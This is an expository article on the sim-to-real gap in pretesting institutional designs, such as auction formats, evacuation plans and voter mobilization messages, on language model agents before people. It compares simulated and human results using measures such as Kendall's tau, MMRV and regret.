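# The sim-to-real gap in testing institutions with language model agents

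## Testing an institution on simulated people before real ones

A government agency that sells fishing licences by auction can choose among several sets of rules. It can take sealed bids and charge the winner either their own bid or the second-highest bid, or it can raise the price step by step until only one bidder remains. Theory predicts how perfectly calculating bidders would behave under each set of rules, but people depart from these predictions, more under some rules than others. The agency would therefore like to try the rules on people, but it can afford only one or two trials. Since the early 2020s, it has also been able to test every set of rules hundreds of times on participants simulated by a language model, and save the human trials for the rules that do best.

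Economists call the rules that fix who may act, in what order, on what information, and how actions become outcomes an institution. A design is one candidate version of an institution or process, which the designer compares with others on a stated goal such as revenue or speed. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. A language model agent is a language model prompted to act repeatedly as a participant in a game, market or group. A pretest is a trial of designs on these simulated participants before any trial with people. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a design's performance in the simulation and its performance with people.

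Testing on simulated people first is attractive mostly because it costs less. The Stanford researcher Jacy Anthis says in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) that research on people is "time-consuming, expensive, and hard to replicate". *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,000 auctions with more than 5,000 simulated bidders, run on OpenAI's GPT-4o for less than $400, or under eight cents a bidder. (LLM stands for large language model.) But if the wrong rules do best in the simulation, the agency uses its human trial on a poor candidate and never tries the good one.

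### How one simulated session runs

Shah and colleagues describe their procedure closely enough to follow it through a single auction.

1. A program draws a private value for each of three bidders, which is what the item is worth to that bidder. In the simplest setting the value lies between 0 and 49, and all values are equally likely.
2. The program writes a separate prompt for each bidder. The prompt contains the rules of the auction, that bidder's own value, and an instruction: "Your top priority is to place a bid that maximizes your expected profit."
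3. The program sends the prompts to the model in separate calls, so no bidder's prompt contains another's bid. Each reply must have two labelled parts, a plan in free text and an action. The program picks out the action.
4. Ordinary code ranks the bids, finds the winner, sets the price and works out everyone's profit. The language model has no part in this step.

Suppose three bidders value an item at 41, 27 and 12, and bid 38, 27 and 10. Under second-price rules, the first bidder wins, pays 27 and earns 14. Under first-price rules, the same bids would leave that bidder a profit of only 3. But the designer can't reuse the old bids to test first-price rules, because bidders who must pay their own bids have a reason to bid lower. The designer instead changes the sentence in the prompt that states the payment rule, changes the matching line of code, and runs the session again. Switching designs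 takes only these steps, which is why a pretest can cover so many of them.

Some institutions require a series of moves, which a model may fail to complete. In the ascending clock auction run by Shah and colleagues, the price starts at zero and rises by 0.5 at each tick, and each bidder must choose at every tick whether to stay or exit. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, stated the best strategy but never completed the tick-by-tick procedure, so the study has no clock bids from it.

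A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A simulated bidder has information about earlier auctions only if the program includes it in the new prompt, and the experimenter decides how much to include. Shah and colleagues included none in their main experiments, so each auction was independent of the others. In a side experiment, they gave bidders a summary of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning.

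Simulated auctions have two sources of randomness, the bidders' values and the model's replies. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), another study of such auctions, treats each auction as a scenario that anyone can rebuild from a prompt template and a random seed, which fixes the values. The model's reply usually varies too, because the program samples it from many likely continuations. A designer can therefore learn very little from one session, and a useful pretest repeats each one many times.

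### Induced values, and the half that a model lacks

The private values in step 1 come from experimental economics. An experimenter cannot see how much a participant wants something, so the experiment uses tokens that are worthless in themselves, and the experimenter promises to buy them back at stated prices. Economists call this inducing values. The economist Vernon Smith supplied the theory. In *Experimental economics*, Smith (1976) argued that decisions by suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help test theories of the wider economy.

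Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, shows how paying participants lets an experimenter set their demand without observing their preferences. Let R(q) be the money the experimenter will pay a buyer for q tokens, and let p be the price of a token in the experimental market. The buyer keeps R(q) − pq and gets satisfaction U[R(q) − pq] from it, where U is a function that nobody can observe. The buyer does best where the derivative, (R′(q) − p) × U′, equals zero. If the buyer always prefers more money to less, U′ is positive, and the condition reduces to R′(q) = p, which does not depend on U. Because the experimenter chose R, they know the demand curve and can calculate exactly how far the market fell short of the best possible result.

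Like a laboratory experiment, a simulated session assigns each bidder a private value, and it keeps that value private more strictly because no bidder can glance at a neighbour's screen. But it leaves out the payment, and with it the preference for more money on which Smith's argument rests. An instruction in the prompt replaces both. The model may follow that instruction closely, or it may drift towards whatever bidding its training text makes likely, and the experimenter cannot raise the payment to tighten control. A language model agent is always asked to act as if its profits were real. Smith considered this arrangement with human participants and thought it could be informative, but that its results would depend more on the particular experimenter, the group of subjects and the difficulty of the task.

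People in laboratory experiments also have preferences that the experimenter did not assign. They find some tasks tedious, and they care what others earn. In two of his experiments, Smith paid traders a commission of five cents on top of their profit, a common way to offset the effort of making a trade. Tedium has no obvious counterpart in a language model, so a pretest can easily miss that a rule wears people out.

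Smith also held that laboratory results should apply outside the laboratory where conditions are similar, and that only further observation could show whether they did. A pretest on simulated people adds an earlier uncertain step, from simulated people to real ones.

### Why a simulated person is harder than a simulated robot

The term "sim-to-real gap" comes from robotics, where it describes the problem of a controller that works in a simulator but fails on the physical machine. An older name for this is the reality gap. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether careful simulation could overcome it. They simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, using detailed mathematical models of how the robot and its surroundings interact, with parameters set by measurement. Roboticists have since added other remedies, including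 domain randomization, which trains a controller across many varied versions of a simulator.

All of this depends on physics. An engineer who simulates a robot arm knows the form of the equations of motion and is unsure mainly about quantities that instruments can measure, such as friction or delay. Nobody has equations of that kind for a bidder or a voter. A language model that simulates one is no easier to understand than the person, because researchers can rarely tell why it gives one answer and not another. If a simulated bidder behaves wrongly, they therefore have no quantity like friction to measure and correct.

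People also change their behavior during a trial. In one of Smith's 1980 markets, the experimenters raised demand each trading period. In the first three periods, all but one of the fifteen trades took place at or below the price that theory predicted. By the fifth, participants expected increases, and only one trade fell below the predicted price. Shah and colleagues' simulated bidders did not adapt in this way when they received a record of past auctions. The markets differed, so the comparison is loose, but a designer who cares how people will bid in the twentieth auction has reason to worry. Outside the laboratory, people also talk to each other and share tricks for beating the rules.

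Unlike a physics simulator, a language model may have been trained on published accounts of the experiment it is simulating, so when it reproduces a famous result, it may be repeating the publication. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that removing names and places from the prompt does not reliably help, since a model can often infer the scenario anyway. A new design being pretested has no published result to repeat, so success on old experiments can overstate how well the simulation will do on the new designs it is needed for.

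The weakness Wu and colleagues emphasise most is that language models behave like an "average persona" and vary less than people do. In a number-choosing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as human players (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers far less often than they did. This lack of variation can change an institution's results. In a second-price auction with ten bidders, the price is the second-highest bid, so simulated bids with the right average but too little spread will tend to make the price too low.

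### A simulation that an institution used

Few organizations have acted on simulations of this kind. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes one that did. From May 2024 to August 2025, the researchers worked with a university's emergency planning team. Their first version had 100 agents reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The team doubted it because nobody could compare the agents' reactions with what students write to each other in private channels. So the researchers switched to the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year and which anyone can watch.

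The final version had about 13,000 agents: students, their families and friends, and volunteer coordinators who direct the crowd. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose where each student or guest would head and wrote the messages they sent to their group. Hand-written rules moved the agents around the stadium and slowed them down in a crush. The researchers then compared designs for a severe-weather evacuation by measuring how long 80% of the agents took to get out. Moving the coordinators made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23.0%.

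The university acted on some of this. The team showed recordings of an earlier version to coordinators in training before the 2025 ceremony. The university later changed its standard procedures to differ by type of emergency and to have coordinators guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is confined to one place. The new exit went to a formal feasibility review.

Little evidence from real people supports these changes. In May 2025 the researchers watched and filmed the crowd leaving the real ceremony, and saw that the worst congestion formed where students went to find their families. The simulation the team had already used in training contained no families, although family and friends made up more than half of those present. The researchers rebuilt the simulation, and in June three members of the team judged that it matched their experience of an ordinary ceremony. The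 researchers did no further checks. No emergency took place, nobody opened the northwest exit for a real crowd, and Li and colleagues state that they "did not directly test implementation results".

The ranking of the designs also depends partly on numbers that the programmers chose. In the published code, a coordinator who disagrees with a passing group's destination makes the group reconsider half the time. If real volunteers persuade groups more often than that, moving the volunteers could matter more than it does in the simulation.

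Li and colleagues value the system for the conversations it started and do not present it as a forecasting tool. They have some reason to value it this way, since planners who saw every agent walking at the same speed immediately asked about people with disabilities. They also found that the simulation's match with an ordinary day made the team willing to trust it in an emergency, but the accuracy of the emergency scenarios remains unknown.

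### The main reason for doubt

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, found the same weakness across the field. They reviewed 35 studies in which language model agents interact with one another. Fifteen relied solely on subjective judgments of whether the output was believable, made in some studies by another language model. Most of the studies rested on a single run, partly because of cost. They estimate that, at June 2025 prices, a simple simulation with 100 agents cost about $5 a run on OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 on GPT-4.1, and that checking how far the results depend on the settings can take a thousand runs.

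Larooij and Törnberg mainly object that researchers often check one thing and then draw conclusions about another. For example, a study of how a platform's algorithm changes behaviour may show only that the simulated posts read like real ones. They ask instead for operational validity, a standard from older simulation research that requires a model to be accurate enough for its particular purpose. This standard applies to any pretest, but the proportions they report may not hold for auctions, where researchers can compare simulations with decades of laboratory results, because many of the studies they reviewed simulate conversation or social media. Their figures also come from a single coder and a search in March 2025.

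A pretest is meant to help a designer choose between designs. To check that it can, the designer needs a human benchmark for at least two designs, meaning the result of a human experiment against which to score the simulation. The designer can then compare the difference between the human results with the difference between the simulated ones. Believable bidders are not enough, and neither is a good match under one set of rules. The graduation project had a benchmark for only one design, the ordinary exit on a day when nothing went wrong.

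## Size, direction and order: what has to carry over

Suppose a market's current rules score 40 out of 100 with human traders, and a designer is considering two replacements. Rules X would score 60 with people and rules Y would score 55, but the designer doesn't know this and has only a simulation as evidence. The simulation can support three kinds of claim.

A claim about size states how much a rule change moves the score, such as 20 points for change X and 15 for change Y. The designer needs to know this when the change is expensive, because a gain of 2 points may not cover the cost of new trading software. A claim about direction states only whether a change helps or harms. A claim about order ranks the designs. When the ranking is the same in simulation and with people, researchers can call this order preservation. At least one study of simulated auctions reports its results on all three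 levels.

If the sizes are right, the directions and the order are right too, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose X and Y would both beat the present rules in human trials, with X the better of the two, but a simulation scores X at 58, Y at 63 and the present rules at 41. Both directions are right, but the order of X and Y is wrong, so a designer with money for one human trial would spend it on Y. With money for two, the designer would also try X and find the better rules. A pretest's usefulness therefore depends mainly on getting the order right, especially near the top.

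### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The error is the simulated score minus the human score. If a simulator makes traders too capable and so adds 20 points to the score under every set of rules, it might give X 80, Y 75 and the present rules 60. These scores are poor forecasts, but the differences between them are exact because the 20 points cancel. The simulator puts X and Y in the wrong order only if the error on Y exceeds the error on X by more than the true gap between them.

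A simple model shows how often this happens. Let D be the true gap. Treat the two errors as draws from normal distributions with the same mean and the same standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between them. The difference between the errors then has variance 2s²(1 − r), and the chance that the simulation reverses the order is

Φ(−D / (s√(2(1 − r)))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the gap and the standard deviation are both 5 points, the chance is about 24% when the errors are unrelated and about 6% when r is 0.8. The mean error does not appear in the formula at all.

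The correlation r is probably high when participants face similar tasks in both designs. For example, if two auctions differ only in the minimum bid, a mistake about how people bid will affect both. The correlation is probably lower between an auction and a negotiation. A single human benchmark is not enough to estimate r.

Running more simulations does not reduce this kind of error. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, explain why repetition looks so effective. As the number of runs n grows, the error in each design's estimated score shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, while the chance of picking the wrong design falls exponentially, provided extreme results are rare enough. But both results concern only chance variation between runs. After ten thousand sessions, the designer knows almost for certain which rules work best for the simulated traders,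 but the formula above still applies to the human ones.

A reversal also matters more when the gap is wide. With unrelated errors and s = 5, a gap of 1 point reverses 44% of the time, for an average loss of 0.4 points. A gap of 5 points gives an average loss of 1.2, and a gap of 10 reverses only 8% of the time, for an average loss of 0.8. The average loss is therefore greatest when the gap is about as large as the simulator's errors. Researchers who use simulation to choose between designs call this average the expected opportunity cost. According to *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms* (2022), risk-neutral users usually prefer it to the probability of choosing correctly, which treats small and large mistakes alike.

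### Measures of agreement

Most studies that compare simulated and real results report one of a few statistics. Here, h is a design's human score and m is its simulated score.

The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs (h, m) lie to a straight line. It is the covariance of h and m divided by the product of their standard deviations, and ranges from −1 to 1. It describes the scores, unlike r above, which describes the errors.

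Kendall's tau uses only the order of the designs. It is the number of pairs of designs that the simulation puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's correlation, common in robotics, also uses only the order, because it is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

Regret is the human score of the best design minus the human score of the design that came first in the simulation.

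The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, comes from robotics. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, along with SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments that stand in for two common robot-arm test setups. They compared policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements of the arm. They wanted the simulation to rank the policies in their real order rather than reproduce each one's real success rate, and they wanted a measure that would give little weight to a swap between two policies of nearly equal quality. The calculation finds, for each design i, the largest human gap |hᵢ − hⱼ| between i and any design j that the simulation puts on the wrong side of it, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these numbers over all designs, so a lower value is better.

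The table applies these measures to the market, where the human scores for X, Y and the present rules are 60, 55 and 40. Simulators A and B are the two already described. Simulator C gets the score for X exactly right but swaps the scores for Y and the present rules.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scores (X, Y, present) | 80, 75, 60 | 58, 63, 41 | 60, 40, 55 |
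| Mean absolute error | 20 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| MMRV | 0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Simulator B has by far the smallest error and a high correlation, but it is the only one of the three that leads to the wrong choice. Its correlation is high because it correctly scores the present rules far below the other two. Without the present rules, the correlation between the remaining two pairs of scores would be −1. Li, Hsu and colleagues object to Pearson correlation on related grounds. It can change a lot with small differences in scores when all the candidates perform about equally, and it is lower for a simulator that gets the order right if its scores follow a curve instead of a line.

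B and C have the same Kendall's tau because each has one pair in the wrong order. The measure ignores the size of the gap and where the pair falls in the ranking. MMRV accounts for the size of the gap, but it also counts mistakes among designs nobody would choose, so C has the worst MMRV score even though it leads to the best rules.

Regret is what the designer cares about, but a single regret of zero is weak evidence, because a random choice among three designs is right a third of the time. Regret also depends on which designs are available. If a regulator forbids X, a designer who trusts Simulator C keeps the present rules and loses 15 points. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, found the same dependence in SIMPLER's published results. Choosing the top simulated policy on each task lost 1.7 percentage points of real success when all six policies were available, but 14.2 points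 with the least favourable pair on each task.

Viola also calculated the worst-case regret for a given value of each statistic. If K designs are compared and one alone ranks first in the simulation, regret is at most K × MMRV / 2. For Simulator B this gives 3 × 3.3 / 2 = 5, exactly its regret. Correlations give much weaker guarantees. With fifteen or more designs, a correlation of 0.9 still allows the largest possible loss. With five designs, the correlation must be about 0.9995 to guarantee a choice within five points of the best. None of the 51 correlations that Viola collected from eleven papers on robot evaluation gave that guarantee. These worst cases cover every possible simulator with the same correlation, and one with ordinary random errors would usually do far better, but a reader cannot tell from the correlation alone which kind of simulator produced it.

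Getting the order right is not always enough, even for choosing between designs. Suppose a designer must choose one set of rules, X or Y, for two towns. With people, X scores 60 in the first town and 40 in the second, and Y scores 50 and 70, so Y is better on average, 60 to 50. In a simulation, X scores 90 and 40, and Y scores 50 and 60. The simulation ranks X and Y correctly in each town, so its MMRV is zero, but it puts X ahead on average, 65 to 55. Viola proves that no statistic that compares designs only within each setting can rule out this error. A designer who needs one set of rules for several groups therefore needs the sizes to be roughly right as well.

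### What robot evaluation achieves

In SIMPLER's tests of six policies on Google's robot, the average MMRV was 0.056 (with success rates measured from 0 to 1) and the average Pearson correlation was 0.924. Li, Hsu and colleagues also ranked the policies by an easier check, how closely each policy's movements matched recorded demonstrations. This gave an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308.

Many newer simulators are world models, neural networks that generate video of what a robot's cameras would show after each movement. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight robot control policies this way and compared the results with RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies by trials on real robots. Each simulated run started from the first camera images of a real one, and GPT-4o scored the resulting video from 0 to 5. The 4,186 runs took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics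 processor. The simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the policies, was 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight would give 0.976, so the order was almost perfect. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring instead, the Pearson correlation was 0.944.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.983, and an MMRV of 0.002 for six RoboArena policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. By Viola's bounds, that MMRV limits the regret to about 0.6 percentage points if there was a single best policy, while the correlation alone limits it only to about 32 percentage points. Both limits assume that the real results are exact. But a success rate from 90 trials can have a standard error of five percentage points, so the policies' real order may be less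 certain than the close agreement with it suggests.

Other results from 2026 are weaker. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on five policies, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones, while varying the lighting, the layout of objects, the wording of instructions and the objects themselves. The average Spearman correlation was 0.70 for the best simulator, REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER, which had no test with new objects. VLA-Arena had a correlation of 1 when the wording changed and 0 when the lighting changed, so a high correlation under one kind of change did not imply a high correlation under another. The policy that came first in simulation was also the best in reality in eight of the eleven comparisons, but always choosing the policy π0.5 would have been right just as often, because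 it was the best in reality in most conditions.

A simulator can be most wrong about the strongest candidates. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports results for another world model, tested for comparison, whose scores for eight policies had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with those from the reference, a conventional physics simulator rather than a real robot. The model underestimated the three best policies, which had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points. As a result, it scored the best policy at 66.7%, below the other two. PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight correctly. In an earlier study of robot navigation, policies trained in simulation exploited the simulator's faults, which produces uneven errors like these.

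Roboticists can measure all this because paired trials are easy for them to collect. The same policy runs unchanged in simulation and on the real robot, and a laboratory can reset the objects so that every policy starts from the same position. Repeating trials does not change how the policy behaves. Even so, roboticists often compare only a few policies. *H2RBench* (2026) pools its results across tasks because rankings of only four methods on each task are unstable. However, a simulator that captures only which tasks are hard can produce a high pooled correlation even if it cannot distinguish the methods.

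A simulation of an institution keeps the rules and replaces the people. In an experiment with people, a group that has traded under one set of rules brings that experience to the next, so the experimenter must recruit and pay a new group or accept that the order of the trials affects the result. Because the members of a group react to each other, a session with twenty traders may count as little more than one observation. Some events cannot be repeated at all. "The 2010 election happens only once," says Sadegh Shirani of Stanford in *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (Kwok, 2025).

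### A simulated election with the right order and the wrong sizes

Shirani was referring to an experiment that Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) ran on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections and reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. About 60 million users saw a social message, which encouraged them to vote and showed how many users had reported voting, along with the faces of up to six friends who had done so. About 611,000 saw an informational message, which was the same but without the faces, and about 613,000 saw no message. The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. The social message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.17), while the informational message had no measurable effect (0.00 points, standard error 0.28). Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social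 influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting.

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) recreates the 2010 experiment with 20,000 language model agents. Each agent had a profile from US census data and a place in a network of real Twitter followers. Versions of GPT-4.1 played the agents, and the more capable versions played agents with more education and more demanding jobs. Over 30 simulated days, the agents read short feeds, liked and wrote posts, and rated how likely they were to vote. On election day, each agent answered 1 for voting or 0 for staying home.

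The social message again had the larger effect. It raised turnout by 3.9 percentage points among agents who saw it, compared with those who did not, while the informational message had no significant effect in three of five repetitions. The simulation was therefore right about which message worked better and about the direction of the social message's effect, but that effect was ten times too large.

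It is less clear how much the matching order supports the simulation. There were only three conditions, and the human data cannot separate the informational message from no message, so the order tests only whether the social message came first. GPT-4.1's training data probably included accounts of the famous Facebook experiment. The simulated messages also differed from Facebook's. On Facebook, both groups saw the counter, and only the faces were different. In the simulation, the social message added the counter, the names of other users and a direct question, "Will you?", and any of these could have produced the gap.

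Shirani and Bayati offer two reasons why their simulation exaggerated the size of the effects. Their agents saw the message for up to 30 days, while the Facebook users saw it for one day. The agents also had nothing to distract them. Both reasons suggest an error that the two messages share, and an error of that kind doesn't change which message has the larger effect.

By contrast, the simulation underestimated the effect on friends relative to the direct effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the social message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends, a ratio of 4.7 indirect votes to each direct one. Nearly all of the influence between friends passed between close friends, who were likely to meet in person. In the simulation, showing the message to everyone raised turnout by 5.6 points, of which 3.9 came from the direct effect and 1.7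 from influence between agents, a ratio of about 0.4 to 1. Shirani and Bayati point out that their agents could not talk about voting outside the network.

This may not matter for a choice between two messages. But suppose a campaign must choose between sending one message to many people and sending it to fewer people who have many close friends. Friends account for about four-fifths of the added votes in the Facebook estimate and under a third in the simulation, so the simulation would undervalue the plan that relies on friends relative to the other, and could rank the worse plan first.

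## Auction formats: where the human order survives

Auctions are easier to check than elections because theory gives an exact best bid under each set of rules, and economists have measured for decades how far people stray from it in the laboratory. Shah and colleagues used these measurements to ask whether language models play badly in the same auction formats that people find hard. The September 2026 version of their study is the most direct test so far of order preservation in an institution.

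### The formats and their best bids

A bidder might value an item at $30 and face two rivals whose values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $49.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a bidder who values the item at $30 must bid less than that to profit. Suppose both rivals bid two-thirds of their values. The chance that a bid b beats them both is then proportional to b², so the expected profit is proportional to (30 − b)b². This is greatest at b = 20, two-thirds of the bidder's value. If all three bidders follow this rule, none of them gains by departing from it, which makes it an equilibrium. With n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of the value.

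In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder who values the item at $30 does best to bid $30 whatever the rivals do. Bidding $35 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $35, and the bidder then wins at a loss. If the bidder offers $25, the outcome changes only when the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30, and the bidder misses a profit.

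In an ascending-clock auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. Our bidder should stay until the clock reaches $30 and then leave. In theory this gives the same result as a second-price auction, but the decision is easier because the bidder only has to compare the current price with $30. Bidders can see when a rival drops out in an open clock but not in a closed one.

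All this assumes that bidders know what the item is worth to them. In a common-value auction, such as one for drilling rights, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only an estimate. The most optimistic bidder tends to win and pay too much, which is called the winner's curse. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) illustrates it with a second-price auction for the combined contents of two wallets. Each wallet holds between $0 and $100, and each bidder sees only their own. Alice has $30, expects Bob to have $50, and bids $80. If Bob reasons the same way, he bids $50 more than he has, so Alice wins only when he has less than $30. She then pays $50 plus Bob's money for a prize worth $30 plus Bob's money, and loses $20 every time she wins. In equilibrium she would bid $60, twice what she has. When researchers ran this game with wallets of $1 to $4, people bid roughly as Alice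 did.

### One scale for people and models

Published auction experiments rarely include the individual bids, so Shah and colleagues rebuilt them from published averages. They assumed that each human bid equals the theoretical bid multiplied by a ratio. Some ratios cluster around 1, some lie above 1 with a long tail, and the rest lie a little below 1. They set the size of each group from the published frequencies and the length of the tail from another published figure. For one second-price experiment, for example, they put 50% of bids at value, 40% above and 10% below, and chose the tail so that the average bid was 8% above value.

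They then scored people and models on the same measure, the scaled mean absolute deviation (SMAD). This is the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. If second-price bidders have values averaging $24.50 and bid $2.45 away from them on average, their SMAD is 10%.

The seven formats differ in their rules and in what bidders know. In the private-value formats, each bidder's value is drawn separately. In the affiliated formats, part of the value is common to all bidders, so a bidder with a high value can expect rivals to have high values too. The human figures for the first- and second-price private-value formats come from *Independent Private Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993).

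GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without long reasoning. The other two are GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length, and Meta's small Llama-3-8B. None of the five was trained on human bids for this purpose. The table gives SMAD in percent, with a dash where a model produced fewer than ten usable bids.

| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
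|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, private | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, affiliated | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, affiliated | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, private | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
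| Open clock, affiliated | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

### Size, direction and order in the results

The models' errors rarely match the human ones in size. Published averages leave some doubt about the human figures, so Shah and colleagues calculated a range for each of the five formats without a common value. GPT-4o falls inside the range in one format, Claude and Gemini in two each, and the other two models in none. A match in one format is also weak evidence of a match in another. Claude's error is almost exactly the same as the human one in the first-price auction but nearly double it in the second-price auction.

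Models also often err in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions with private values, 67% of human bids were above value and only 6% were below. Of the bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude mostly overbid, as people do. In the affiliated version, all five models mostly underbid. In first-price auctions, however, both people and the three large non-reasoning models mostly bid more than the equilibrium amount.

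Part of this mismatch may come from comparing novices with practised bidders. The human figures exclude early rounds where their source does. In one of the underlying experiments, people also bid far too low in their first few auctions and began to overbid only later. The simulated bidders had no such practice, and giving them a record of past auctions did not help.

The order of the formats matches the human one more closely. Over the five formats without a common value, Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's ranking and the human one is 0.60, meaning that eight of the ten pairs of formats are in the human order. For Claude and Gemini it is 0.67, over the four formats in which each had enough bids. All three models do worse in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do, and all three do better with a clock than with sealed bids wherever there are enough data. GPT-5-mini's ranking is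 meaningless because it bids so close to equilibrium that the ranking compares errors of 0.1% with errors of 1.4%. Llama-3-8B ranks the three sealed-bid formats in the reverse of the human order.

Both pairs of formats that GPT-4o ranks wrongly involve the closed clock. One error is minor, because the two human figures differ by only 0.2 points. The error in comparing the open and closed clocks matters more to a designer. People bid better when they can see rivals drop out, with a SMAD of 3.5% in the open clock and 5.8% in the closed one. GPT-4o did equally well without that information, so a pretest would suggest that displaying it has no benefit.

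Shah and colleagues leave the two common-value formats out of the ranking because errors in them are on a different scale. Between these two formats, people and all five models did worse under first-price rules. In a separate experiment, the winning GPT-4o bidders lost more as the number of bidders grew, from an average of $2.54 with four to $5.55 with seven. People in the original laboratory experiment lost $1.68 with four and $3.68 with seven.

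However, the common-value result is weaker than it looks. In the simulated auctions, the item was always worth between $20 and $29, and the prompt included this range. An average loss of $5.55 means that the typical winner paid about $30, more than the item could be worth. People fall for the winner's curse because they overlook what winning implies about their rivals' estimates, which is a subtler mistake than ignoring a limit stated in the instructions. The study's formula for the correct first-price bid is also unsuitable, because it applies only to estimates far from both ends of the range of possible values. For an estimate of $24, it gives a bid of $37. If the simulated bids were scored against that formula, the formula may account for some of GPT-5-mini's apparent errors.

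### Two attempts at prediction

A designer wants to know what happens when the rules or their presentation change, so Shah and colleagues tested two changes with known effects on people.

The first was to describe a second-price auction as a clock. Bidders still submitted one sealed bid, but the prompt explained that the price on a clock would then rise and that each bidder would drop out automatically at their bid. This description makes people bid closer to their values. Among the models, it cut GPT-4o's SMAD from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. Shah and colleagues argue that Gemini was already bidding too well to improve. That would explain an unchanged score, but not one that nearly doubled. Claude's small gain is also doubtful, since the share of its bids within 2% of value fell from 28% to 7%. *Engineering Simplicity* pooled four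 model families and found that two descriptions of this kind had no reliable average effect, though they greatly improved bidding by Google's Gemma and greatly worsened Gemini's.

The human treatment also differed from that of the models, which only read about a clock. In the laboratory, people watched a clock play out their sealed bids in one auction after another, and the benefit appeared after the first round or so.

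The second change was to the closing rule in an online marketplace. eBay auctions end at a fixed time, and many people wait until the last moment to bid. Amazon's early auctions stayed open longer if a late bid arrived, and late bidding was much less common. In the simulation, three GPT-4o bidders had ten periods in which to raise their maximum bids. With a fixed end, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 63% of auctions (19 of 30). Under a rule that extended the auction after a late winning bid, this fell to 7% (2 of 30).

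The effect is large and in the right direction. But late bidding on eBay is one of the best-known findings in the economics of online markets, and the prompt told the bidders they were in "an eBay auction". GPT-4o's bids may result from reasoning that waiting helps only when the closing time is fixed, or they may reproduce descriptions of eBay bidding in its training data. Running the same auctions under an invented name, with an unfamiliar closing rule, would help distinguish these explanations.

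### Why the order may match for the wrong reason

The ranking measures how far bids are from the theoretical bid, which changes with the format even when the bidder's behavior stays the same. A bidder who ignores the payment rule and always bids 85% of their value bids 15% too low in a second-price auction, where the best bid is the full value. In a first-price auction with three bidders, where the equilibrium bid is 67% of the value, the same bid is 27.5% too high. The first-price auction therefore counts as harder, although the bidder did the same thing in both. The same happens with any fixed share above 80%, and below 80% the order reverses.

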